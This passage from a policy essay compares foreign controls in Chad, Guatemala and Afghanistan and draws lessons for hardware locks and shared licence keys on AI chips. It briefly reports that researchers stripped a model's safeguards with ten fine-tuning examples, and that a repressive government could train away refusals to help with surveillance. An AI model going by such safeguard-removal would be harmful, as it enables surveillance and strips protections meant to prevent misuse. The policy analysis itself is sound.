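Chadians gained some things from the oil money. The paved road network grew from 300 to 1,200 kilometres, and the share of people with clean water rose from 34% to 48%. But the government also built 14 hospitals and 85 health centres that could not treat anyone because they lacked staff, equipment or medicine. On the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, Chad fell from the 29th percentile in 2000 to the 4th in 2007.

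The evaluators do not claim that the programme caused this decline. They think that without it, the companies would still have built the pipeline a year or two later, with weaker environmental protection and probably less money for health and schools. The government blamed rebels armed by Sudan, who attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008. It also complained that the rules were too rigid to allow for a war, and it had a point, since even a decent government would have wanted to buy weapons at the time.

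The 5% for the oil region was the part of the scheme that worked best. By 2008, a committee that included local chiefs, civil society representatives and members of parliament had spent nearly 80% of about $110 million on projects such as water, electricity and markets. The evaluators found political interference and too little consultation with villagers, but no expensive projects of little use. The committee had no foreign members, and it kept its share of the money when the law changed in 2005.

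After the World Bank left, some local organisations said they had lost their only means of being heard. The Bank's private-sector arm stayed until 2012. The *Compliance Appraisal Report* by CAO, the World Bank Group's own complaints office, cites the arm's exit as a reason for closing a case about the pipeline without a full investigation. People who thought the World Bank Group had harmed them could no longer hold it to account.

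### Guatemala's commission against impunity

Guatemala's civil war ended in 1996, but networks that had grown out of military intelligence moved into organised crime and kept allies inside the state. About 93% of the murders committed in 2006 went unsolved, according to International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018). The networks had threatened some members of Guatemalan human rights groups, and these groups pressed for outside help.

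Guatemala argued at length over whether to consent to an agreement with the United Nations. Its Constitutional Court rejected the first one in 2004. In December 2006 the government signed a narrower one to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG). The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. anti-crime plan up for vote in Guatemala* reported that a congressional committee voted against it the following July and that critics called it a violation of sovereignty. The full Congress approved it on 1 August 2007. Two years later, 105 members from every party voted to extend it, according to CICIG's *Now we need the tools* (2009).

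Some of the politicians who agreed to foreign controls may have misjudged what they were accepting. *The Creation of the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala* suggests that the first government to support the idea wanted short-term benefits.

The commission had broad but incomplete powers. Under the *Agreement between the United Nations and the State of Guatemala* (2006), published by WOLA, the UN Secretary-General appointed the commissioner and foreign donors funded the commission. Its staff could enter state buildings, demand documents and join criminal cases, and they had immunity from Guatemalan courts for their work. But they worked alongside Guatemalan prosecutors, and Guatemalan judges decided the cases. The agreement expired every two years unless both sides renewed it.

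The commission's investigations in Guatemala led to 1,540 indictments in 120 cases (Call and Hallock 2020, *Too Much Success?*). The most important was a customs fraud case that became public in April 2015 and eventually implicated President Otto Pérez Molina. In early May, as protesters filled the capital, he wrote to the UN to extend the commission's term (letter in the United Nations treaty records). By September, Congress had lifted his immunity, and he had resigned and gone to jail.

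This outside control restrained a ruler more effectively than any other in the three countries. It succeeded because Guatemalans did most of the restraining. A judge issued the arrest warrant, Congress voted, and crowds made it hard for either to back down. As Zimbabwe's judges did in 2019, some Guatemalan institutions stood up to a ruler, but they had evidence and protection from foreigners.

Ordinary people probably also became safer. International Crisis Group compared Guatemala's murder rate with that of a statistical composite of similar Latin American countries. After 2007 the rate fell by an average of 5% a year in Guatemala and rose by 1% a year in the comparison group, which implied at least 4,500 fewer killings over ten years. Trejo and Nieto-Matiz (2023), in *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence Through Internationalized Prosecution*, also attribute the decline to the commission's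 work with local law enforcement. An earlier version of their study used the same kind of comparison and put the number of lives saved at more than 18,000. The estimates differ so much because they depend heavily on which countries go into the comparison, but both indicate that killings fell relative to similar countries.

The commission was also popular. Haering (2019), in *Comisión Internacional contra la Impunidad en Guatemala (CICIG)*, puts its approval between 65% and 85% over its last five years, while Call and Hallock say it never fell below 70% in the final years. Either figure shows that people in former colonies do not always resent a foreign-run body with power over their politicians.

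The commission also drew criticism from people who were not suspects. International Crisis Group's *Learning to Walk without a Crutch* (2011) warned that the justice system could become dependent on outsiders. IBI Consultants, a security consultancy, pointed out that the commission relied on the state it was investigating for offices, security and trustworthy colleagues. Others objected to its choice of cases. It helped pursue the Bitkovs, a Russian family who had fled persecution at home and then, prosecutors said, obtained Guatemalan papers corruptly. American opponents of the commission accused it of serving Moscow. Nobody proved this, but it is fair to ask why a body set up to fight armed networks was pursuing refugees over their papers.

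Jimmy Morales, a television comedian, won the presidency in 2015 on public anger over the customs case. He supported the commission until it investigated him, his brother and his son in 2017. He then tried to expel its head, the Colombian judge Iván Velásquez, but the Constitutional Court stopped him. On 31 August 2018, with dozens of military officers around him, he announced he would not renew the commission's mandate, and the army sent armoured jeeps past its offices. He later kept Velásquez out of the country despite another court ruling.

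Morales also tried to win over Washington, the commission's largest donor. He moved Guatemala's embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and later signed an agreement with the United States on asylum seekers. International Crisis Group's *Curtain Falls on Guatemala's International Commission against Impunity* (2019) concludes that the Trump administration was ready to give up the fight against corruption in exchange for goals like these. The commission closed on 3 September 2019.

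Its Guatemalan colleagues could not leave so easily. Over the next few years, dozens of prosecutors and judges went into exile, and others went to prison. In 2023, voters elected Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, and prosecutors tried to keep him from taking office.

In *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future*, López and Dancy (2026) tested whether this mixture is typical. They interviewed more than two dozen Guatemalan judges, prosecutors and lawyers, then analysed human rights prosecutions of officials around the world from 1970 to 2020. These prosecutions tended to coincide with more civic activism and more polarisation, but had little apparent effect on democratic institutions. Most of the trials involved no foreign commission, so the findings are about prosecutions rather than foreign control.

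### Afghanistan's frozen reserves

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion in New York and roughly $2 billion elsewhere abroad. The United States immediately froze the money in New York. No Afghan institution agreed to this, and the takeover itself triggered the freeze, before the new rulers had done anything with the money.

In February 2022 President Biden set aside $3.5 billion, half of Afghanistan's reserves in New York, for the benefit of Afghans. He left the other half there, where relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 were trying to collect on court judgments against the Taliban. A federal judge ruled against the relatives a year later, and they appealed. The former Afghan president Hamid Karzai called Biden's decision an atrocity against the Afghan people. The reserves backed the country's currency and some of its private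 bank deposits, so it was hard to describe dividing them with American claimants as protecting Afghans.

Afghan banks ran short of dollars and limited withdrawals, and importers struggled to pay foreign suppliers. UN agencies expected nearly 23 million people, more than half the population, to go seriously hungry that winter. This was partly due to drought and the sudden loss of foreign aid, which had paid for about three quarters of public spending. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the freeze from the effects of the drought and lost aid. American officials issued licences for humanitarian payments, but many foreign banks still avoided Afghanistan, much as Adobe had read the sanctions on Venezuela too broadly.

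In September 2022 the United States and Switzerland created the Fund for the Afghan People, a foundation in Geneva, and moved the $3.5 billion into it. It had four trustees at the start:

- Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, a former Afghan finance minister and central bank governor
- Shah Mehrabi, an economics professor in the United States who sat on the Afghan central bank's governing council
- Alexandra Baumann, a Swiss diplomat
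- a US Treasury official, first Andrew Baukol and later Jay Shambaugh

The money in the Afghan fund was meant to steady the currency and pay for essentials such as imported electricity. All four trustees had to approve each payment. In January 2025 the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported that the fund had grown with interest to nearly $4 billion and had spent nothing for the benefit of Afghans. He also suggested that Congress and the president might consider taking the money back.

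The United States had real reasons to be cautious about returning Afghanistan's reserves. Senior officials at the Taliban-run central bank were under sanctions, and in July 2022 an American drone strike killed the leader of al-Qaeda at a house in central Kabul. Washington said it would return the reserves once the central bank was free of political interference, had controls against money laundering and accepted an outside monitor. The money also still exists and might pass to a better government, whereas Chad put its $36 million fund for future generations towards a budget deficit.

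Before he became a trustee, Mehrabi had proposed a compromise: the central bank would receive perhaps $150 million a month and lose it if auditors found misuse. In August 2022, more than 70 economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, asked Biden to return the whole sum.

The Taliban did not change course. They kept girls out of secondary school and in December 2022 banned women from universities. They raised about $2 billion a year in taxes and customs duties. The UN flew in some $1.8 billion in cash during 2022 to pay for aid. The cash helped steady the currency and offset part of the harm the freeze had done, while the reserves remained in Switzerland.

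### The three controls compared

| | Chad | Guatemala | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the control? | World Bank, through an account in London | UN-appointed commissioner, working with local prosecutors | US government, then four trustees for half the American share |
| Who consented? | President and a weak parliament | Government and elected Congress | No Afghan institution |
| What triggered it? | A change in the law | Evidence against particular people | The Taliban takeover |
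| How did the ruler respond? | Diverted the payments, then repaid the loans | Courted Washington and refused to renew | Kept the same policies and raised other revenue |
| What did citizens get? | Roads and water, but worse government | A president on trial and probably fewer murders | Scarce cash, with the savings preserved |
| How did it end? | Repayment in 2008 | Expiry in 2019 | Still frozen in early 2025 |

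Consent seems to have helped. Guatemala's commission had the strongest claim to consent and the best results, and its popularity made attacking it politically damaging for Morales. But the commission did not last, because a later president could withdraw the consent an earlier one had given. A foreign control meant to survive a bad ruler would have to be harder for a government to leave, and would then lose some of the legitimacy that helped the commission.

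The protectors' other interests shaped much of what happened in each country. In Chad, the World Bank had its reputation to consider, and it gave way within months to a government that controlled the oil. In Guatemala, the United States gave up on the commission when Morales had something else to offer. In Afghanistan, it weighed the needs of Afghans against counter-terrorism and the claims of its own citizens. These decisions did not require bad faith. American officials had supported the Guatemalan commission generously for a decade.

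### What carries over to AI chips

A lock inside a chip would be harder to get around than the London account. Déby could ask the oil companies to pay somewhere else, but a ruler could not send a chip's licence request to a more sympathetic issuer, because the chip accepts only the signatures its maker built it to recognise. The ruler would also have little to withhold, since the world wanted Chad's oil but hardly anyone abroad would miss the output of a data centre in Accra. He would have to bargain with something else, such as migration or an embassy, and Morales showed that this can work.

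Delay would also favour the keyholder. Morales got rid of the commission mainly by waiting for its mandate to run out. With an operating licence, deadlock would stop the chips instead of freeing the ruler from outside control. That would fix the commission's weakness but introduce the one that paralysed the Afghan fund, where a single trustee could block any payment.

Chad escaped the World Bank's controls by repaying its loan, and a country with locked chips might be able to escape by buying replacements. If the two thousand chips in Accra cost $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $60 million, close to what Chad paid the World Bank. A ruler with oil or minerals could afford that if someone sold unlocked chips. Chinese manufacturers might sell them, unless China had joined the scheme. If every manufacturer fitted the lock, there would be no unlocked chips to buy, and the lock would constrain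 rulers more than any of these three controls did.

Speed is a larger difference. The customs fraud investigation in Guatemala took about a year to reach the first arrests, with wiretaps and access to state records. A keyholder renewing licences quarterly would have to sign or refuse about four times in that period, mostly before it had good evidence. With daily licences, it would have to decide every day. The World Bank's freeze left time to negotiate because Chad's government had other money for a few months. Chips with a one-day licence would stop working before talks began.

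The commission could also charge one official and leave the ministry running. Refusing to sign for a shared data centre would be more like freezing a country's reserves than arresting a president. The UN got cash to aid agencies without going through the Taliban. Keyholders could do something similar with computing by arranging for hospitals to rent machines in another country before letting the local ones stop. They would have to prepare this well in advance, and hospitals would have to be willing to send patients' records abroad.

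Delay also does more harm with chips than with reserves. The Afghan reserves earned interest while the trustees waited, but idle chips earn nothing and would be outdated after three years. Keyholders therefore could not tell citizens that they were keeping the asset safe for a better government.

In Chad, the oil companies published how much they exported and at what price, and the evaluators thought this openness was nearly unique in Africa. But it remained unclear how the government spent the money. Keyholders would have the same trouble seeing what the chips were used for.

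Foreign keyholders would need people inside the ministries and data centres who were willing to give them information. The agreement with Guatemala promised security for witnesses and others who cooperated with the commission, even after its work ended, but it relied on the Guatemalan government to protect them. The prosecutors who fled had trusted an arrangement that their own president could end, and anyone in Accra who gave information to a foreign keyholder would be taking a similar risk.

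## Ways of dividing the keys that try to meet the objection

Whoever sets the voting rule for a shared key has to choose between making foreign control too easy to escape, as it was for Chad's president, and letting each keyholder block a decision indefinitely, as each trustee of the Afghan fund could with payments.

With *n* keys, *k* required signatures and *h* keys under the ruler's control, the ruler needs *k* − *h* signatures from outsiders, and the outsiders need *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to cut the country off. Adding the two numbers makes *k* cancel out:

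(*k* − *h*) + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *n* − *h* + 1

Changing the number of required signatures therefore cannot improve both protections. Each extra signature the ruler has to collect reduces by one the number of outsiders needed to shut down the hospitals. The table shows this for seven keys, three of which the ruler controls.

| Signatures required (*k*) | Outside signatures the ruler needs | Outside refusals that stop the chips | Total |
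|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If four signatures are required, a ruler needs only one dependable foreign friend to do as he likes. Requiring seven forces him to satisfy all four outsiders, but it also lets any one of them stop the chips, even just by missing a deadline.

The total rises only if more keys are outside the ruler's reach. With thirteen keys, ten of them outside it, and eight required signatures, the ruler needs five outside signatures and the outsiders need six refusals. Both numbers are much better than in the small scheme. But the extra keyholders help only if they decide independently. If six of the ten outsiders follow Washington's lead, Washington alone can supply the five signatures or the six refusals.

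### Regional bodies, courts and rich countries

Critics who object to keyholders from former colonial powers might accept regional bodies. Suppose the African Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS hold two of the four outside keys in the table, and two great powers hold the others. If the chips need five signatures, three refusals are enough to stop them, so the great powers cannot cut Ghana off unless at least one African body also refuses to sign. But the ruler needs only two outside signatures, and the two African bodies could supply both.

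He might well get them. Both organisations answer to presidents, who are slow to punish one another. West African troops helped remove Yahya Jammeh in the Gambia, but only after he had lost an election. The African Union usually suspends governments that take power in a coup but seldom acts against established presidents who repress their opponents. Regional keys would probably work best against coups and rulers who refuse to leave office, and worst against a president like Museveni.

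*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives poorer states a similar role, as a bloc that jointly holds one key. If every approver must sign a change to the rules, the bloc could stop a change that the United States and China both wanted. It would have less power under the study's alternative, a vote in which some countries have more votes than others and even large companies might have some.

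According to the study, major states would probably insist on a veto even then, because without one, the others could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. Ghana has the same reason to want a veto but lacks the bargaining power to get one. It could also be outvoted inside its own bloc.

Giving a key to a domestic court or ombudsman would keep more of the decision among Ghanaians. If the holder were independent, it would also make the ruler need more signatures from others. Suppose the chips need five signatures to run, and one of the ruler's three keys goes to a court he cannot control. He then needs three signatures from others instead of two, and it still takes three refusals to stop the chips.

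Designers could go further and make the chips stop only if the court and a majority of the foreign holders both refused. The foreign holders could then never cut Ghana off by themselves, which would meet most of the objection. However, a ruler who captured the court could keep the chips running without foreign approval. If the chips instead needed approval from both the court and a foreign majority, the ruler could not do this, but the foreign holders could again stop the chips by themselves.

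In Ghana the natural candidate to hold a key is the Commission on Human Rights and Administrative Justice, which already serves as ombudsman, though the president appoints its head. A key would give such a body more force than a legal ruling does. Guatemala's president was able to defy his Constitutional Court by keeping a foreign judge out of the country, but if the court had held a key, he could not have run the chips without its signature. That power would also give a ruler more reason to fill the court with allies.

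Rich countries could also put their own compute under the same lock. The simplest version in the study is a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding operating licences. According to the study, blocs would probably not use the veto often, and its purpose is to help countries that are behind in AI persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

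Even a small share in such a veto would be more than any poor country has today, and it would bring these countries much closer to the equal terms that Ypi demands. Citizens might lose some protection, because a keyholder whose own data centres needed other states' signatures would hesitate to offend a ruler with friends among those states. But the harder problem is getting the leading countries to agree. The study concedes that they would be giving up a very significant advantage. It suggests that lagging states would have to use their military and economic strength while they still have it, but Ghana has much less of that strength than China.

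### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less equal arrangement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that did not comply could not import the most advanced chips in large quantities.

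The agreement would develop in four stages. Manufacturers would first give each chip a unique identity and record it in a registry. Sellers would then document every change of owner, and auditors would make random checks. In the third stage, chips would contain security features, possibly including operating licences and shared control over large training runs, which Belfield likens to "distributing a veto". Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last stage.

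The agreement needs active participation from only a few places that control chip production: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Poorer countries would mostly be buyers who had to meet the standards. In return, the agency would have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, for example by helping poorer countries build skills and computing infrastructure. Belfield also mentions a French commission's proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing in developing countries.

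Belfield concedes that critics may see an unfair divide between countries that are allowed a dangerous capability and countries that are not, as they do with the nuclear treaty. He replies that American chip controls already affect the whole world and are likely to stay, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to satisfy them. This argument has some force for Malaysia, which cooperated with Washington but still ended up on the list of countries that need a licence, and would be better off with a published standard and an independent inspector.

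Enforcement would still be one-sided. Chip-producing countries would also have to follow the agency's standards, and they could punish one another by withholding supplies, since none of them makes advanced chips alone. But a country like Ghana, which only buys chips, would have no supplies to withhold if a producer broke the rules.

It would also do little for people under a repressive government. Belfield's standards address unsafe or insecure training of the most powerful models. A government could run mass surveillance on an ordinary national data centre, train no large models and still comply fully. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly recommends that any agreement deal only with genuine threats to international security. Both proposals could therefore give foreigners leverage over a host state without giving its citizens the protection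 that supporters of foreign keyholders promise.

### A narrow list of reasons to refuse

Another reform would leave the keys where they are but limit the reasons for refusing a licence. The easiest reason to check is that a country has exceeded a numerical limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to halt AI training above a set amount of compute, because anyone can measure compute before a dangerous ability appears. A keyholder in a dispute with Ghana over cocoa tariffs could not easily pretend that Ghana had exceeded that amount.

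Better algorithms soon make any fixed threshold out of date, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. A host state would want to know who sits on the panel, because the panel would take over much of the keyholders' discretion.

A compute threshold also misses most repression. Police who buy a finished face-recognition system and run it on street cameras don't need to train anything. Chips can't easily detect the abuse either, because it often depends on what people do with the results of a computation. A list that covered repression would need terms such as "mass surveillance", and somebody would have to decide when those terms applied.

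The treaty could give that decision to a body the keyholders do not control, such as a United Nations commission of inquiry. This would guard against invented accusations, but such inquiries often take a year or more, and a ruler could do a great deal in that time.

Keyholders might also lengthen the list later. The 2025 study on hardware guarantees considers rules that would limit future rules, but finds that an idea like "do not disadvantage particular states" is hard to express precisely enough for a machine. A simpler option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. That would reassure a host state, but keyholders could not respond to a new kind of abuse.

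### Renewal by parliament and the right to appeal

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recommends that rules enforced through chips expire unless the authorities renew them. In Ghana, parliament could vote on renewal every five years, so that the parliament elected in 2032 would not be bound by a decision made in 2027. The chips would need a built-in way to drop the licence requirement, because parliament cannot change a key wired into silicon.

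The effect of a "no" vote matters more than how often parliament votes. If the chips stopped working when the agreement lapsed, members would be voting under a threat. If the chips instead kept working without outside control, a ruler with an obedient parliament could end that control as easily as Déby changed Chad's oil law. A compromise would lift the control only after the next election, so the government that ended the agreement could not be sure of benefiting. This would offer little protection where the ruler also controlled the elections.

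Gomes also wants a tamper-evident log of every licence and enforcement decision. Civil society groups would have formal seats in the oversight system and could challenge decisions before an independent review body. Ghanaian campaigners could then contest a refusal that harmed hospitals, or perhaps a signature that helped the secret police. This would provide some of the outside scrutiny that Buchanan and Keohane ask for.

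Somebody still has to decide whether the chips run during an appeal. If they keep running, a thirty-day hearing adds fairly little harm when police have been spying for years, but it could be disastrous during a massacre. If they are shut off, a hospital that wins its appeal may have gone a month without its computers. An open log could also endanger informants, so the review body would probably have to hear some evidence in private.

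### Exempting hospitals and other essential services

The threat to hospitals is among the best reasons to reject a foreign key, so exempting hospitals would remove much of the harm. The 2025 study suggests separating chips used to develop AI from chips used to run finished systems. A veto would apply fully to the development chips, while the chips running finished systems would keep the guaranteed baseline of computing that Petrie and colleagues proposed. Gomes would also soften the penalty, so that a chip that missed a compliance check would lose some abilities instead of shutting down immediately.

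Surveillance mostly uses finished systems, and a model that transcribes doctors' notes can also transcribe tapped phone calls. If the exemption covers that model wherever it runs, the police can use it too. Exempting only particular chips in particular hospitals would be safer, but inspectors would have to make sure that the police did not use them, and critics of foreign control would have some reason to object to the inspectors as well.

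### Open and auditable hardware

Some governments will suspect that the chip contains a second, undisclosed key. The 2025 study takes this fear seriously, citing long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. It favours open-source components because outsiders can examine them, but acknowledges that even a published design may hide a subtle flaw. Very suspicious states might insist on designing the hardware jointly and having every design choice explained.

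Even if the design is sound, someone could tamper with the devices in the factory. The study proposes testing about one finished device in a thousand and sending devices to customers at random. If someone had tampered with a thousand devices, the testing would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. By the same arithmetic, the chance would be about 86% for two thousand, the number in the Accra example, but only 18% for two hundred. Random delivery helps more, because a saboteur could not choose which chips went to Ghana.

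Gomes wants open standards for how chips prove they comply, but would let companies patent the internal design of the security processor. Patents disclose a good deal about an invention, but a country looking for a hidden key would want to see the whole design.

Ansari thinks the realistic goal is hardware that reveals tampering, not hardware that nobody can break into, and takes nuclear inspections as the model. This would require regular inspections by teams that include people the host state trusts. Citizens would lose no protection, because a lock with no hidden key restrains a ruler as well as a lock that has one. But inspections would not satisfy anyone who objects to the key they already know about.

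There may be little time for careful design. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for an international treaty are the least developed, while the period in which a few companies make nearly all the relevant chips may be ending. According to the 2025 study, an international body will probably start with an interim standard based on existing technology. An early member such as Ghana might therefore get the version it had least reason to trust.

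### Contracts, second suppliers and the case against full ownership

A country can also reduce its dependence without accepting any foreign key. Schoemaker, writing for the consultancy Caribou after the Fable 5 cut-off, thinks the obvious way to do this, owning everything, is mostly a trap. He draws on the digital policy scholar David Eaves, who argues that no country, including the United States, can own every layer of its technology. A national champion might protect users from a foreign shutdown, but it could also burden them for decades with a worse product that was just as hard to leave, which Schoemaker calls "sovereignty theatre".

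He expects exit rights and open standards to do more good, because a shutdown only inconveniences a customer who can easily change supplier. He warns that in Canada, where three American companies hold about 85% of the cloud market, domestic replacements could lock customers in just as firmly.

The argument is persuasive for software and models but weaker for chips, because few companies make good ones and a buyer cannot transfer a locked chip to a different keyholder. Schoemaker also undervalues ownership. A data centre that Ghanaians own and run can keep working during a dispute with the US government, provided its chips have no lock.

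*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) turns the same idea into a more definite plan. It recommends that organisations use at least two independent AI suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese. Organisations should also keep a downloadable (open-weight) model at home as a fallback and regularly test that they can switch to it. Where suppliers will agree, contracts should require notice before a cut-off, though no contract can override a government order like the one in June 2026.

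Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could build enough domestic capacity to run models for government and essential services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than ten million. Training a leading model from scratch would cost billions, which almost no one can afford. They also cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

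### Open-weight models and Gomes's paradox

The open-weight fallback has become much better. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned). Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so two thousand suitable chips in Accra could in theory run about thirty copies. British and American government testers found that it still trailed the best closed models at hacking. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

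Governments could still limit the supply of such models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that same month, and China could stop its companies from releasing future ones. They therefore advise countries to store the weights locally. Neither government could then switch off those copies, though they would gradually fall behind newer models.

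Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models for safety may make people less safe, which is the paradox in his title. Most countries in the Global South cannot train large models, so downloading one is one of the few ways they can gain their own AI capacity. If governments block this without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers that regulators cannot reach.

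His evidence for this shift is only indirect. He cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. Both examples involve people evading other kinds of restriction, so they do not show what would happen if open-weight models became harder to get.

Gomes accepts that openness is risky, because anyone who can modify a model can remove its safeguards. In one experiment he cites, researchers did this with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. He would therefore put the controls in the chips, which would record large training runs, prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models and report regularly to an oversight body. Brazil would then be less dependent on the companies that make models but would face a new kind of control over its hardware.

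He warns against "verification infrastructure that the Global South can use but cannot govern". Regional authorities under the African Union, ASEAN (the Southeast Asian bloc) or Mercosur (the South American one) would do the checking, settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Enforcement would need approval from several parties. This gives poorer states a larger role than Belfield's agreement does, but they would still depend on the few companies that build the hardware.

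### Regional compute pools and the domestic ruler

Sharing data centres would make independence cheaper for small countries. The European Union already pools supercomputers, and the United Nations Development Programme's timbuktoo initiative is setting up shared AI computing for African start-ups and universities. Schoemaker prefers this to a separate system for every country, though he cautions that much new "sovereign" compute in Africa has foreign finance and chips. African governments would also have to break their habit of making separate deals with suppliers.

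Most of these options do nothing to restrain a domestic ruler, and some help him. A second supplier protects the secret police as well as hospitals when the first one withdraws. The Israeli military unit that lost some Microsoft services reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. An open-weight model is even more useful to a repressive government, which can train away any refusals to help with surveillance and doesn't risk a foreign company closing its account.

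A foreign key might encourage this kind of independence. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe, Russia and China built their own satellite navigation systems, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, because the United States could deny them its GPS signals. Europe did so despite being an American ally. A lock on AI chips would give other countries a similar reason to make unlocked ones, which dictators would be eager to buy.

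A regional pool could restrain a ruler slightly. If Ghana's share of the machines were in Senegal, Ghana's president could not seize them, and the operators could suspend an account that his police were abusing. He would probably respond by keeping police work on chips at home. To oversee that work, Ghana would need a domestic body with the legal power to inspect government AI systems, which Woodward and Rogoyski count among the forms of control available to a country without its own leading AI companies. An independent ombudsman could use that power to expose abuse without being able to cut off a hospital's AI service, but stopping the abuse would still depend on courts, voters or officials willing to act on the findings.
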